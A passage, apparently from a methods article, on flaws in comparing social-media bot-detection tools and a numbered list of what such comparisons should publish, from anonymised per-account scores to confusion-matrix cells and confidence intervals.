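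Neither the bootstrap nor DeLong's test corrects for choosing a model on the test set, as Antenore and colleagues did with Light and D, or for making many comparisons. Comparing three tools in pairs on six datasets gives 18 comparisons for each measure, so at the usual 5% level about one would look significant by chance even if all the tools were equally good.

### What a comparison should publish

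1. **Scores for each account.** Publish one row per account with its label, its source dataset and every tool's score and scoring date. Readers can then calculate AUC, try other thresholds and repeat the tests above. Replace account names with random numbers, because a public list of names and bot scores could harm people whom a tool has misjudged.
2. **The threshold rule.** Give the rule, the resulting threshold for each tool and the accounts used to set it. If the conclusions change at other reasonable thresholds, show the results at each one.
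3. **Prevalence.** Give the share of bots in the test set and the range expected where people will use the tool, with precision recalculated for both ends of that range.
4. **The four cells.** Publish them for every tool on every dataset. For Light on Midterm, they are 29 bots caught, 8 missed, about 264 humans wrongly flagged and about 7,152 correctly cleared. Those four numbers are enough to recover the F1 of 0.176, and they make it obvious that the recall depends on 37 accounts.
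5. **Coverage.** Report how many bots and how many humans each tool could score, why it could not score the others, and how the analysis treated them. Include any accounts on which a tool withheld judgement.
6. **Intervals.** Give one for each measure and one for each difference between tools, and explain whether they come from resampling accounts, botnets or the model's weights.
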